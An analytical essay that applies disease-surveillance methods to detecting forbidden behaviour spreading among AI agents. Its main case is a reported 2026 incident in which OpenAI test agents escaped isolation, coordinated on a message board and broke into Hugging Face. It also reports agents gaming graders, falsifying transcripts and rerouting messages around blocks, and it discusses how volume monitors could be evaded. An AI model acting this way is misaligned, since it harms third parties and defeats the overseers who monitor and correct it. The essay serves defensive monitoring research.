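A behavior can spread among these copies without any change to the model. One agent writes down an instruction, a plan or a way of working, and another reads it in a message, a shared file or a stored memory and begins to follow it. Much of this is ordinary teamwork. It becomes a problem when the operator has forbidden the behavior or doesn't know that the agents are in contact.

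Three terms from epidemiology help describe how behavior spreads among agents. The reproduction number (R) is the average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. The generation interval is the time between one agent becoming affected and the next agent catching the behavior from it. Superspreading means that a few agents cause most of the spread.

### The Hugging Face incident

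In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but many made contact through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The fullest account of the agents' behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They counted about 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. The two reports give this timeline:

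| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a request for other agents on the package server |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detects network scanning. Staff trace it to a test whose agents use the server as a message board, and let the test continue |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity takes the server down. Staff find that someone has gained administrator access |
| July 6–7 | OpenAI rebuilds the server, which wipes the old messages, and resumes testing |
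| July 8, about 23:00 | An agent sets up what becomes the main message board |
| July 9, 08:30 | Agents run their own code in a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI detects unusual requests on its internal systems |
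| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events by then.

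OpenAI's systems raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, none of which came from counting messages. The July 4 outage was in effect a volume alert with a very high threshold, since the activity became obvious only when it overloaded the server. Staff then closed the security hole, but incident response leaders did not realize that agents were communicating or why it mattered. Agents had a new message board less than three days after the rebuild.

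Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Like Yemen's diarrhea alerts before the cholera outbreak, the June 27 alert came early but led to no intervention. A more sensitive detector would not have helped much in either case.

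### Did messages increase before the damage?

The main board was busy almost from the start. In the three hours after its first message, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or about 400 an hour, compared with an average of about 520 an hour up to the end of July 13. The baseline would have been unusually simple, because isolated agents should send one another no messages. Slow growth hidden by a rising baseline was therefore not a problem here.

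How much warning this would have given depends on the harm. The first loss of data from Hugging Face came about 54 hours after the board's first message, but the break-in at Modal's customer came after only nine and a half hours. Messages peaked on July 11, the day of the main attack. METR estimates that roughly 60% of the board's messages and files that day were about Hugging Face, so the peak was partly the attack itself.

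The number of different agents writing to the package server would have been a better measure of spread than the number of entries. Agents had a legitimate reason to use the server, and the board consisted of about 1.2 million entries on it. About 1.05 million of these were fragments of 5,855 files that agents had split up to share. One file could add hundreds or thousands of entries, so the entry count mostly measured file sharing.

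The same part of the server held another 18.8 million entries that were not messages. METR's team estimated from a sample selected by an AI model that more than 90% of these came from other attempts to cheat on the tests, and less than 5% from normal use. Someone who looked only at the total number of entries would have seen that something was badly wrong with the server, but not that agents were working together.

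OpenAI reviewed an earlier training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. During that run, the rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of its more serious forms, such as passing on data that the agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A count of all unauthorized messages would not have shown this increase.

OpenAI prefers to monitor content. It says its current system, which examines agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, much as Google rebuilt its flu model after the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. Detecting one known event in hindsight also doesn't show how often the system would raise alerts on ordinary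 days.

### One source or a chain?

The board's early growth looks more like an outbreak from a contaminated well than a disease passing from one agent to the next. In a well outbreak, the number of cases depends on how many people drink the water. Agents found the board independently because they were searching the same server. The number of agents posting reached 53 after three hours but only 76 after six, and many more joined after OpenAI launched further batches of agents on July 10 and 11.

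They also had the same reason to search it. The test contained 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, apparently because some were impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could work on a task for longer were also more likely to end up on the board. An operator who saw many agents misbehaving at once could easily mistake a shared cause like this for contagion.

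The attack spread through the board. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and another repeated it and posted the result. By that afternoon, the share of the board's agents taking part had risen from about 20% to more than 90%, including agents that may have joined only briefly. Because a single post could reach every reader, the number of agents involved could grow much faster than if each had to persuade the next.

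METR also followed a harmless habit, the use of personal mailboxes on the board. One agent set up a mailbox on July 9, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. The first clear case of copying came several hours after that, when an agent inspected a mailbox that was about seven minutes old and made its own. By the end of July 13, agents had sent about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes. A generation interval can evidently last only minutes, though this is a single observation, not an average. Because agents can apparently invent the same habit independently, a rising count can't establish that they are copying each other.

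Some evidence suggests superspreading. One coordinating agent sent around 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it, directly or through others. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. Agents that received this work did not necessarily take up a forbidden behavior because of it.

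Activity fell after about 01:30 on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents stopped at once for reasons METR could not determine. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by then or did so soon after. It is impossible to tell whether losing the coordinators mattered more than losing so many agents at once.

Calculating R would require knowing which message led each agent to join. METR could trace nearly any message to the agent that wrote it, but when an agent has read hundreds of messages, there may be no single one that led it to join. The data also include only agents that used the board, so they do not show what share of the agents that could have joined did so. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found errors in that analysis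 and expect that others remain.

### How many contacts are enough?

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because the researchers know where the behavior started. In the simplest model of an epidemic, each contact passes the behavior on with probability $p$. An agent with $c$ contacts then affects $p \times c$ others on average, and the behavior keeps spreading if

$$R = p\,c > 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \frac{1}{p}$$

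With a 10% chance per contact, an agent needs more than 10 contacts. With a 1% chance, it needs more than 100.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that make an agent pass them on. They set up teams of six agents to work on a programming project, gave one agent in each team an idea to promote, and let each agent take 30 turns. They counted an agent as infected only if it clearly advocated the idea in its own notes at the end.

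Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. The belief that AI systems should dominate humans spread in teams of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not in teams of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Devotion to whales also spread in teams of Haiku. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to pass the idea to the rest. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune.

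Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited. That is fair for small teams, but a team of six is too small to detect a low infection probability. If 100 exposures produce no infection, the probability could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, 34 contacts would be enough for R to exceed 1, and the message board in the Hugging Face incident had hundreds of readers.

Multiplying $p$ by the number of readers is also misleading when the readers are copies of one model. The copies will probably respond alike, so a message may persuade nearly all of them or only a few. The same average R could therefore come from many harmless episodes and an occasional very large one.

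Counting messages or finished tasks might have detected some of this spread. In one team, agents discussed whales at length and started a conservation project, so they probably sent more messages than usual. In another, agents stopped working on their assigned task, which would have reduced the amount of finished work. But teammates are supposed to message each other, so their baseline is above zero, whereas the baseline for OpenAI's isolated agents was zero. The researchers had to read the agents' notes to decide which agents were infected.

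### Spread through shared files

Agents that never exchange messages can still affect one another through shared files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated workplaces and households in which each person has an assistant with a private memory. The assistants read and write files only when their users ask them to. An attack spreads only if one assistant remembers content from a file and reproduces it in a new file, and another assistant then reads and remembers that content.

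The 36 simulations each had 3 to 12 assistants and ran for 10 to 20 time steps. In larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, and the longest chains had eight steps. If each step succeeded half the time, a particular eight-step chain would succeed in 0.4% of attempts. So either the success rate per step was high, or the attack had many possible routes through the files.

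Contact rates mattered here too. Assistants received an average of 1.2 files from other assistants in the least busy simulations and 4.6 in the busiest. Since another assistant sent each of these files, the averages are roughly the numbers of contacts in the formula above. For R to exceed 1, the chance of infection per file would have to be above 83% in the least busy simulations and above 22% in the busiest. The true thresholds are higher, because files that an assistant shares before it becomes infected cannot spread the infection.

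The generation interval in such a system depends mainly on the users. An infected assistant does nothing until somebody asks it to write, and the new file has no effect until somebody else's assistant opens it. In a real office that could take minutes or weeks, and a simulation's time steps do not correspond to either.

Counting files would have missed this spread. The simulation fixed in advance which files the assistants would read and write, so the totals were the same with and without an infection. In the main version of the attack, infected assistants also contacted an outside service, so the number of outgoing connections might have risen. That increase would help reveal the infection only if the assistants seldom made such connections for ordinary reasons.

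The 60% to 80% figure comes from an attack that the researchers tuned to each model, putting more effort into some models than others. It indicates what a determined attacker might achieve, but it is weak evidence of how far an accidental mistake would spread.

### Rare to start but easy to join

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), by Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent, examines accidental behavior and separates three processes. In accidental mutation, an agent starts doing something forbidden on its own. In contagion, another agent takes up the behavior. In recovery, an affected agent recognizes the problem and stops. This separation is useful because an agent that almost never starts forbidden behavior might still readily copy it from others.

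Researchers gave agents 20 tasks in which a forbidden action was possible. With a normal start, agents in four tested setups carried out the action in 0% to 5% of cases. When the agents instead took over work in which a modified model had already begun to pursue the forbidden goal, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when a user directly asked for the same harmful result.

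If these rates also applied to messages between agents, two or three contacts would be enough to keep a behavior spreading. But the test made contagion easy because the agents received the unsafe task as their own unfinished work, with an instruction to continue. A message from an unknown agent has less authority. The experiment also ended with the first recipient, so it did not show whether that agent would pass the behavior on.

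The low rates are equally uncertain. A true rate of up to 14% is compatible with seeing no forbidden actions in 20 tasks. Even if only one agent in 10,000 started something forbidden, a test with 20,000 agents would produce two such cases on average. Wu and colleagues say they measured neither how often such behavior arises naturally nor a self-sustaining outbreak.

Counting activity would probably not have separated the agents that continued from those that stopped. Both inspect files and run commands, and an agent that spends time correcting a problem may be busier. The researchers instead used protected records of the forbidden actions, which works if someone has listed those actions in advance.

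They also checked whether supposedly separate test environments were isolated from each other. In one widely available setup, they could pass data between two environments with the standard tools. They had supplied the address themselves, so this showed that the route was possible but not that an agent would find it.

### Predicting a crowd from one agent

Unlike a patient, an AI agent can answer the same question hundreds of times under identical conditions, so researchers can measure one agent carefully and try to calculate what a whole population would do. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this approach with simulated social networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent saw a political post, learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, and decided whether to share it too.

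The calculation worked only when it used measurements of how each agent responded with different numbers of contacts. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the proportion was the same, but the probability that the agent would share it was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored this difference were wrong, and the errors were usually larger in networks where some agents had far more contacts than others.

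These results undermine the threshold of $1/p$, which assumes that every contact has the same effect. Here the effect of one more contact depended on how many others had already shared the post. Some networks therefore had a tipping point. In the network with the most uneven numbers of contacts, between 6% and 15% of agents had to share a post at the start for it to reach half the population. In a sparse network, the post about gun rights reached about 73% of agents after 1.6% shared it at the start.

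Counting shares would record such a cascade perfectly, because sharing is the behavior that spreads. But the count might give little warning, because it stays low below the tipping point, and above that point most of the increase can come within a few rounds.

The prediction also depends on knowing which agents are connected to each other. Baumann and Starnini knew this because they built their networks, while OpenAI believed that its agents had no connections. Baumann and Starnini's agents all used the same small model, had no memory and made a single yes-or-no choice. Deployed agents remember earlier messages, run on different models and work for people who may intervene.

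### What happens outside the simulation

None of these experiments includes the ordinary traffic of a deployed system, whereas the Seattle simulation used real daily counts. For AI agents, comparable data would be months of normal messages, file changes and outgoing connections, including busy days when a company launches a new batch of agents. Without such records, researchers can use the experiments to estimate how far a behavior spreads, but not how often a harmless surge in activity would look like that spread.

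An operator's records may also miss part of the spread. METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged files through outside services, although most communication went through the main board. In a separate episode cited by Wu and colleagues, the revision histories of a wiki called DSEWiki contained about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents had traded answers and ways around restrictions. A count of messages on OpenAI's servers would have missed those posts, just as New York's emergency department counts missed patients who went to hospitals outside the system.

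## What the health cases imply for counting AI agent activity

The health cases are the closest thing to a track record for volume-based detection, which means raising an alert from the amount of activity without reading its content. They compare as follows:

| Case | What it counted | Reference data | Caught | Missed | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, stomach illness, 2001–2004 | Emergency visits for diarrhea and vomiting | Outbreaks reported in other ways | Seasonal norovirus and rotavirus | All 49 reported outbreaks | 236 in 33 months |
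| Four US states, 2007–2008 | Diagnoses at doctors' offices and clinics | Clusters found by ordinary surveillance | 2 chickenpox clusters | All 124 known clusters | 62, in 17 groups |
| Ontario, 2013–2015 | Emergency visits | None | No outbreaks | Unknown | 1,969 |
| Seattle simulation | Emergency visits and hospitalizations | Simulated outbreaks | 34% to 54%, depending on the method | 46% to 66% | 3.65 a year per series |
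| US national alert list | Emergency visits by syndrome, county and age | None | Unknown | Unknown | 35,000 a week |
| England, 2013–2015 | More than 12,000 daily series | Staff judgment | 62 increases worth passing on | Unknown | 67,505 |
| Google, spring 2009 | 45 search queries | CDC's ILI figures | 3% of the excess illness | 97% of it | None issued |
| Google, 2012–2013 | About 160 search queries | CDC's ILI figures | The flu season, at 2.7 times its size | Its start, by eight weeks | None issued |

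The counts worked best for illness that was common, widespread and expected. They often showed the arrival of flu or norovirus before other sources did, but they rarely revealed a small outbreak that nobody already knew about.

Whether a system detects an outbreak depends on who appears in its data as well as on the outbreak's size. The 2009 pandemic was enormous, yet Google's estimates missed nearly all of its first wave. *Effective Detection of the 2009 H1N1 Influenza Pandemic* reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs detected the same pandemic from visits to its 153 hospitals and 774 clinics. Sick veterans appeared in the visit data, whereas flu patients made few of the searches that dominated Google's model. New York's stomach outbreaks similarly went unnoticed because most of the patients stayed at home. Users of *ESSENCE*, the software behind the national alert list, can add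 school absences, drug sales and calls to poison centers, which cover some of the people who never go to a hospital.

The exceptions fit this explanation. In the outbreak on the Peruvian navy ship, the school outbreaks in Alberta and the asthma spike in England, the affected people were in the data, and there were enough of them to stand out from ordinary variation.

For AI agents, then, a count can work only if affected agents do more of whatever the operator counts and the increase is large compared with normal fluctuations.

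### A fleet of 10,000 agents

In a hypothetical company, 10,000 agents send each other an average of 50,000 messages a day, or five each. The daily total has a standard deviation of 5,000 after adjusting for the day of the week. A forbidden behavior then starts to spread, and each affected agent sends 20 extra messages a day. That number is plausible because the first 53 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident sent about 22 messages each in three hours.

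An alert at 2.33 standard deviations gives an alert rate of 0.01, as in the Seattle simulation. The number of affected agents it takes to reach that threshold is

$$\frac{2.33 \times 5{,}000}{20} = 582.5$$

or 583 agents. If the number of affected agents keeps doubling, it takes 9.2 doublings to get there from one. By then the behavior has reached 5.8% of the fleet, and the alert is still no better than a coin toss, because on half of all days ordinary variation pulls the total below its expected value. For a 95% chance of an alert on a given day, 994 agents have to be affected.

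The company could look for smaller outbreaks by dividing the fleet into 100 equal groups. If the groups vary independently, each has a standard deviation of 5,000 / √100 = 500. With 100 tests a day instead of one, each test needs an alert rate of 0.0001 to keep the total number of false alerts the same. That puts the threshold at 3.72 standard deviations:

$$\frac{3.72 \times 500}{20} = 93$$

An outbreak confined to one group reaches 93 agents after 6.5 doublings, so the grouped count can catch it while it is much smaller than 583 agents. But 93 agents are nearly the whole group of 100, and even if all 100 were affected, the alert would go off on only 61% of days. The alert could help protect the other 99 groups, but it would come too late to protect the first.

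These figures depend heavily on why the total varies. If agents sent messages independently, the standard deviation of the daily total would be only √50,000 = 224. Most of the assumed standard deviation of 5,000 must therefore come from something that affects many messages at once.

Suppose the variation comes from busy days that raise every group's count by the same percentage. Comparing each group with the rest of the fleet then removes most of it, leaving a group of 500 messages with a standard deviation from chance of about √500, or 22 messages. Five affected agents are now enough. But real messages come in bursts. If every exchange consists of ten messages, the standard deviation rises to 71 and it takes 14 agents.

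The opposite problem arises if the groups do vary independently. A standard deviation as large as the average probably means many quiet days and a few very busy ones, and a bell curve describes that pattern poorly. With an exponential distribution, for example, a group would cross the threshold on 0.9% of days instead of 0.01%, and the company would get almost one false alert a day. A few months of message logs would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

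| Where the behavior spreads | Count that could detect it | Affected agents needed | Doublings from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | Whole fleet | 583 | 9.2 |
| Within one group, groups vary independently | That group | 93 | 6.5 |
| Within one group, groups vary together | That group compared with the rest | 5 to 14 | 2.3 to 3.8 |
| Anywhere, without extra messages | None | No number is enough | None |

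If the behavior crosses group boundaries, most of the benefit of grouping disappears. With 583 affected agents spread evenly, each group has about six. Together these six add 117 messages, which is less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Comparing groups would not help because they would all rise equally. The company would also need to keep the fleetwide count, as New York ran a citywide scan alongside its spatial ones. Running both at these thresholds would double the false alerts to about seven a year.

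If affected agents send no extra messages, the total message count has the same 1% chance of triggering an alert as on any other day, even when the behavior has reached all 10,000 agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work in a shared digital environment. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent, a version of Claude Sonnet, to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them there was none. The file could spread the false belief without agents messaging each other. A count of file operations might have revealed the search, but only after the agents had accepted the mistake.

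### From doublings to hours

How much warning an alert gives depends on how fast the behavior spreads. If the number of affected agents doubles once a day, the fleetwide count reaches its threshold on the tenth day. If it doubles every 30 minutes and growth never slows, 583 agents are affected after 4.6 hours and the whole fleet in less than seven hours, before the first daily total arrives.

Counting every hour is faster but less sensitive. If hours vary independently, the hourly standard deviation is about 1,021 messages, and the threshold must be 3.34 standard deviations, or about 3,400 extra messages, to keep the same number of false alerts. If affected agents each spread 20 messages over a whole day, it would take about 4,100 of them to reach that threshold. It would take only about 460 agents at the pace of the first three hours on the Hugging Face attackers' board, which was about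 7.5 messages per agent per hour. A sensible system would use several windows at once, as New York did with its one-, two- and three-day counts, and either accept the additional false alerts or raise the thresholds.

Steady doubling is an optimistic assumption. In one simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single assistant infected 19 others, although the estimates for each model are based on only 19 to 30 early infections. In the most uneven network that Baumann and Starnini simulated, the most easily spread post reached its tipping point when 5.6% of agents shared it at the start. Deployed agents may have different tipping points, but an alert that triggers only when 5.8% of the fleet shows the behavior could plausibly arrive just as the behavior takes off.

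### The wiki as a real series

Unlike the simulations, the wiki on which OpenAI agents traded answers in the summer of 2026 provides a record of real activity from an unplanned episode. Lütje (2026) analyzed 14,591 archived edits from May 24 to July 2, along with the wiki's request log, in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*.

Counting edits would have worked well here. Four days accounted for 78.9% of the edits, and the other days averaged about 87 each. Only 202 edits in the whole period came from addresses outside Microsoft's cloud. Lütje takes these to be the human share, which puts ordinary traffic at about five edits a day. Agents began coordinating on the morning of June 16, and the site had 2,603 edits that day, so almost any threshold would have triggered an alert. The site was quiet and the surge was huge, the same conditions that made the Peruvian outbreaks easy to detect.

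The same data show how much depends on what the operator counts. A limit on edits per internet address would have detected nothing, because the 14,591 edits came from 14,277 addresses. The archive contains 3,103 user names, but Lütje estimates that they belonged to about 876 separate runs of the evaluation, with alternative methods giving roughly 800 to 1,400. The busiest hour was a poor guide to when the agents cooperated most, because 1,769 of its 2,350 edits came from one runaway loop that copied the same four lines onto 293 pages.

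The counts could not establish that agents copied each other, either. Among newcomers who used a particular kind of label, 40.2% had previously requested pages containing such labels, compared with 31.7% of newcomers who did not use one. Lütje first read this as transmission but later withdrew the claim, because agents that chose similar pages might have behaved alike anyway. It was also impossible to distinguish contagion from surges caused by many agents starting at the same time.

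### Where agents are easier to monitor than patients

An AI operator can, in principle, record every message, command and network connection of every agent, whereas a health department never has a record of everyone who is ill. Complete records would remove the main reason New York missed stomach outbreaks, which was that most patients never appeared in the data.

The logs have gaps unless the operator designs them carefully. Bühler and Biagiola (2026), in *AgentSpy*, point out that an agent's own record can omit what happens in other programs it starts. Their tool runs the agent in an isolated environment and records its system calls and network traffic from outside. A count based on test results would have missed what they found in tasks where the agent had passed the usual tests three times out of three. In 18% of these tasks the agent had also done things unrelated to the task, and in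 7% it had read the files used to grade it.

The operator can also check an alert quickly. New York investigators waited five weeks for laboratory results on one alert about stomach illness, and by then the patients had recovered. An agent's transcript is available at once, and the operator can search it, rerun the task or ask another model to summarize it. Investigators in New York could not resolve some alerts, such as the cluster of fever patients during the SARS scare, but an operator could often resolve a comparable alert about agents within an hour.

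But a quick answer speeds up the response only if staff know which answers require action. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the June 27 alert to agents using the package server as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. Ontario's health agencies had much poorer information, but they faced the same problem of deciding how to respond to an alert.

### Where agents are harder to monitor

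Patients change their habits slowly, and much of the change follows the calendar, but a fleet of agents can change overnight when the operator installs a new model, rewrites the instructions or allows longer runs. In the invented fleet, a release that made agents send 25% more messages would add 12,500 a day, more than the 11,650 needed for an alert. A 25% drop would be worse, because a real outbreak would then have to reach 1,208 agents to cross the old threshold.

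Changes in instructions can affect harmful behavior even more than they affect volume. In a test that OpenAI created after the July incident, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. A baseline from one setup may therefore be useless for another, even with the same model.

Copies of a model also tend to act together. Differences in people's immunity, jobs and habits usually slow a virus down, but a persuasive message reaches thousands of agents with much the same dispositions. According to METR, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board on July 11 soon joined the attack. Using different models reduces this similarity but does not remove it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question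 wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Similarity among agents affects false alerts as well as real outbreaks. Wu and colleagues note that shared instructions and model versions can cause failures to cluster without contagion. If thousands of agents receive the same impossible task, they may all start probing the network in the same hour. The usual threshold formulas assume that chance variation partly cancels out across individuals, which may not be true of these agents.

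Finally, agents can react to the monitoring, whereas patients don't stay home to keep a symptom count below its threshold. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its sample expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use, so it and METR may have examined different records. In the cases METR saw, agents wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than human reviewers, so this is weak evidence that they would try to evade a volume monitor. An agent trying to evade one could offset its forbidden messages by sending fewer ordinary ones.

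Blocking one route can also move the activity somewhere the monitor does not cover. After the July 4 outage, OpenAI restricted the requests agents could make to the package server. Agents had previously left notes in files, and on July 8 they began writing messages in folder names. They may have switched because folder names still worked, rather than to hide, but a monitor that counted only new text files would have missed those messages.

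### Proposals for detecting spread by volume

No published system appears to have measured how well activity counts detect behavior spreading among agents. Three sources describe similar monitoring, but none gives a false-alert rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends watching for spikes in the volume of messages between agents, mainly as a sign that they are stuck in a loop. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a standard way for agents to report what they are doing, and suggests alerts for a burst of registrations from unknown agents or for an agent that delegates an unusual number of tasks. OpenAI lists "volumetric detection" among the protections it has added to network connections since July.

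Applying the health results to AI agents is therefore an inference, based on arithmetic that holds for any noisy count and on the wiki and Hugging Face episodes, not on a trial. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) borrows a different public health method, the cohort study, which would follow a population of agents to see whether a behavior is associated with a higher risk of a later event. That could help an operator decide which behaviors to count, but it would not raise an alert.

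False-alert rates do exist for detectors that examine the content or structure of agents' work. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of agents' runs. The judge caught 95.4% of the runs in which an agent went rogue and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest. A detector based on fixed rules caught 86% of the rogue runs but wrongly flagged 78% of the others. With 8.1% of the test runs rogue, 60% of the judge's alerts were correct, compared with 9% for the fixed rules.

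*StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate, but it would be extraordinarily high for an ordinary fleet. If each of the invented company's 10,000 agents completed one run a day and ten agents were affected, the judge would raise about 9.5 correct alerts and 559 false ones a day, so only 1.7% of alerts would be correct. *Skynet* (2026), which looks for unusual patterns in whole workflows, reports a false-positive rate below 1% in all four of its test scenarios. It reports that generic methods that look for anomalies in the network of contacts have a rate of 2% to 6% when they detect a competitive share of problems. For a fleet running 10,000 workflows a day, even a 1% rate would mean 100 false alerts a day, about as many alerts as England's whole team handled.

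*Recursive Governance* (2026) has the clearest result. Its monitor flagged all seven agents whose behavior the researchers had altered and none of the ten unaltered ones. With only ten unaltered agents, however, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 26%. The altered agents were also well above the threshold, at 3.3 to 8.3 times its value, and the simulation generated each agent's behavior independently, so it could not include contagion.

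Some evidence indicates that the pattern of contacts contains more information than their number. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) tried to identify what kind of task a group of agents was performing without reading any content. The full set of clues scored 0.66, compared with 0.31 for the length of the record alone and 0.11 for guessing. Early identification was much harder, with the full set scoring 0.37 after a tenth of the workflow. The test involved normal tasks rather than outbreaks, but it suggests that an operator should record who contacts whom as well as how often.

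### How to design a count for agents

New York divided syndrome visits by all other visits so that a hospital's failure to report would not look like a drop in illness. An operator can similarly divide messages by the number of active agents. If the invented fleet grows to 12,500 agents and nothing else changes, the total crosses the alert threshold, but the ratio stays at five messages per agent. The operator should also count how many different agents are unusually active. The wiki's runaway loop would then have counted as one agent instead of 1,769 edits.

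An operator can also create a comparison group that no health department could. It could give a random tenth of its agents the same model, instructions and kinds of tasks as the rest, but no way to reach other agents. A new release or a batch of impossible tasks would change behavior in both groups, while contagion would change it only among the connected agents. The comparison couldn't use messages, since isolated agents can't send any, so it would have to use something both groups can do, such as trying to reach forbidden addresses. The isolation also has to be real, which OpenAI's was not. Wu and colleagues suggest testing it by writing a unique marker in one environment and trying to read it from another.

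Thresholds should be based on how many alerts staff can review, since most of the 35,000 weekly alerts in the United States go unread. If a team can read one alert a day from the 100 groups, each group can have an alert rate of 0.01 instead of 0.0001. An outbreak in one group then needs to reach 59 agents instead of 93 to be detected, but the team receives about 365 false alerts a year instead of four. Each additional breakdown of the data uses up some of the team's review capacity. CDC's national program already covers more than 7,500 facilities, according to *Mapping the Surveillance Data Infrastructure in the U.S*, and dividing their patients by age and syndrome multiplies the number of series to test.

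Review time matters as much as the number of alerts. *Visualization techniques and graphical user interfaces in syndromic surveillance systems*, a summary of a 2007 workshop, observes that the speed of detection depends largely on how long epidemiologists take to separate real outbreaks from false alarms. For agents, Wu and colleagues' model makes the cost of delay explicit. In its simplest form,

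$$R = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\,q$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which an affected agent contacts others, $q$ is the chance that a contact adopts the behavior, and $1/\gamma$ is the average time before the affected agent recovers or somebody stops it. If an agent would affect three others in six hours, stopping it after two hours brings $R$ down to 1.

OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That is fast enough for this example, but it also makes false alerts more disruptive, because each one may stop legitimate work. The operator therefore has to choose an alert threshold based on how many pauses it can tolerate, as well as how much time it has to read alerts.

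Counting something closer to the forbidden behavior would help more than adjusting the threshold. If the invented company ran *StepShield*'s judge on one run per agent per day and counted the flags, it would expect about 560 false flags daily, with a standard deviation of about 23 if the errors were independent. At the same alert rate of 0.01, 60 affected agents would trigger an alert, compared with 583 when counting messages. The method is no longer purely volume-based, because the judge reads content, but nobody has to investigate the 560 flags one by one. Health departments do the same when they count fever with a rash instead of all fevers. The main risk is that copies of one judge make the same mistake on the same day, which would raise the count without an outbreak.

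The Seattle researchers tested the sensitivity of their methods by adding simulated outbreaks to real data. An operator could do the same with a copy of its message logs, varying each simulated outbreak's size, speed and starting day, and including days when it launched a new batch of agents. It could also let a harmless habit spread among live agents and see whether anyone noticed, much as volunteers with invented SARS symptoms tested New York's hospitals. A live test would include the staff's response, which simulations on stored data can't measure. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes to check regularly that its controls work. Wu and colleagues ask that results include false alarms, time to detection and time to containment, at a realistic rate of failures.

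Google did not use the CDC's weekly figures to correct its flu estimates during a season. For agents, the comparable reference data would come from reading a random sample of transcripts, including many from agents that raised no alert. Sampling only the alerts would hide the outbreaks that the system missed, as it did in England and Peru.

Reading a random sample of transcripts can also be as effective as counting for detecting spread. When 583 of the 10,000 agents are affected, a sample of 50 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, while the fleetwide message count has a 50% chance of raising an alert. The sample reveals the spread only if the reader recognizes the behavior. With five affected agents, the same 95% chance would require about 4,500 transcripts, so a well-designed group count could do better with small, concentrated outbreaks.

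Gaps and side effects in the monitoring can also distort the count. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* proposes that monitors report whether they are working, so that a monitor's silence is not mistaken for low agent activity. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that total traffic hides what individual agents do, and that separate monitors can make a coordinated attack look like unrelated faults. In the production system described in *Nautilus Compass* (2026), some false alerts came from automatic notices that the software had inserted into the agents' conversations. Filtering out these notices reduced false alerts by an estimated 80% in the developers' own sessions.

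Outsiders could only guess which of Google's many changes to its search engine had distorted the flu estimates. An AI operator knows when it changed a model, an instruction, a tool or the number of agents, and it can record those dates alongside the counts. It could also introduce each change to half the groups first, to measure how much the change shifts the baseline before the other half receives it.
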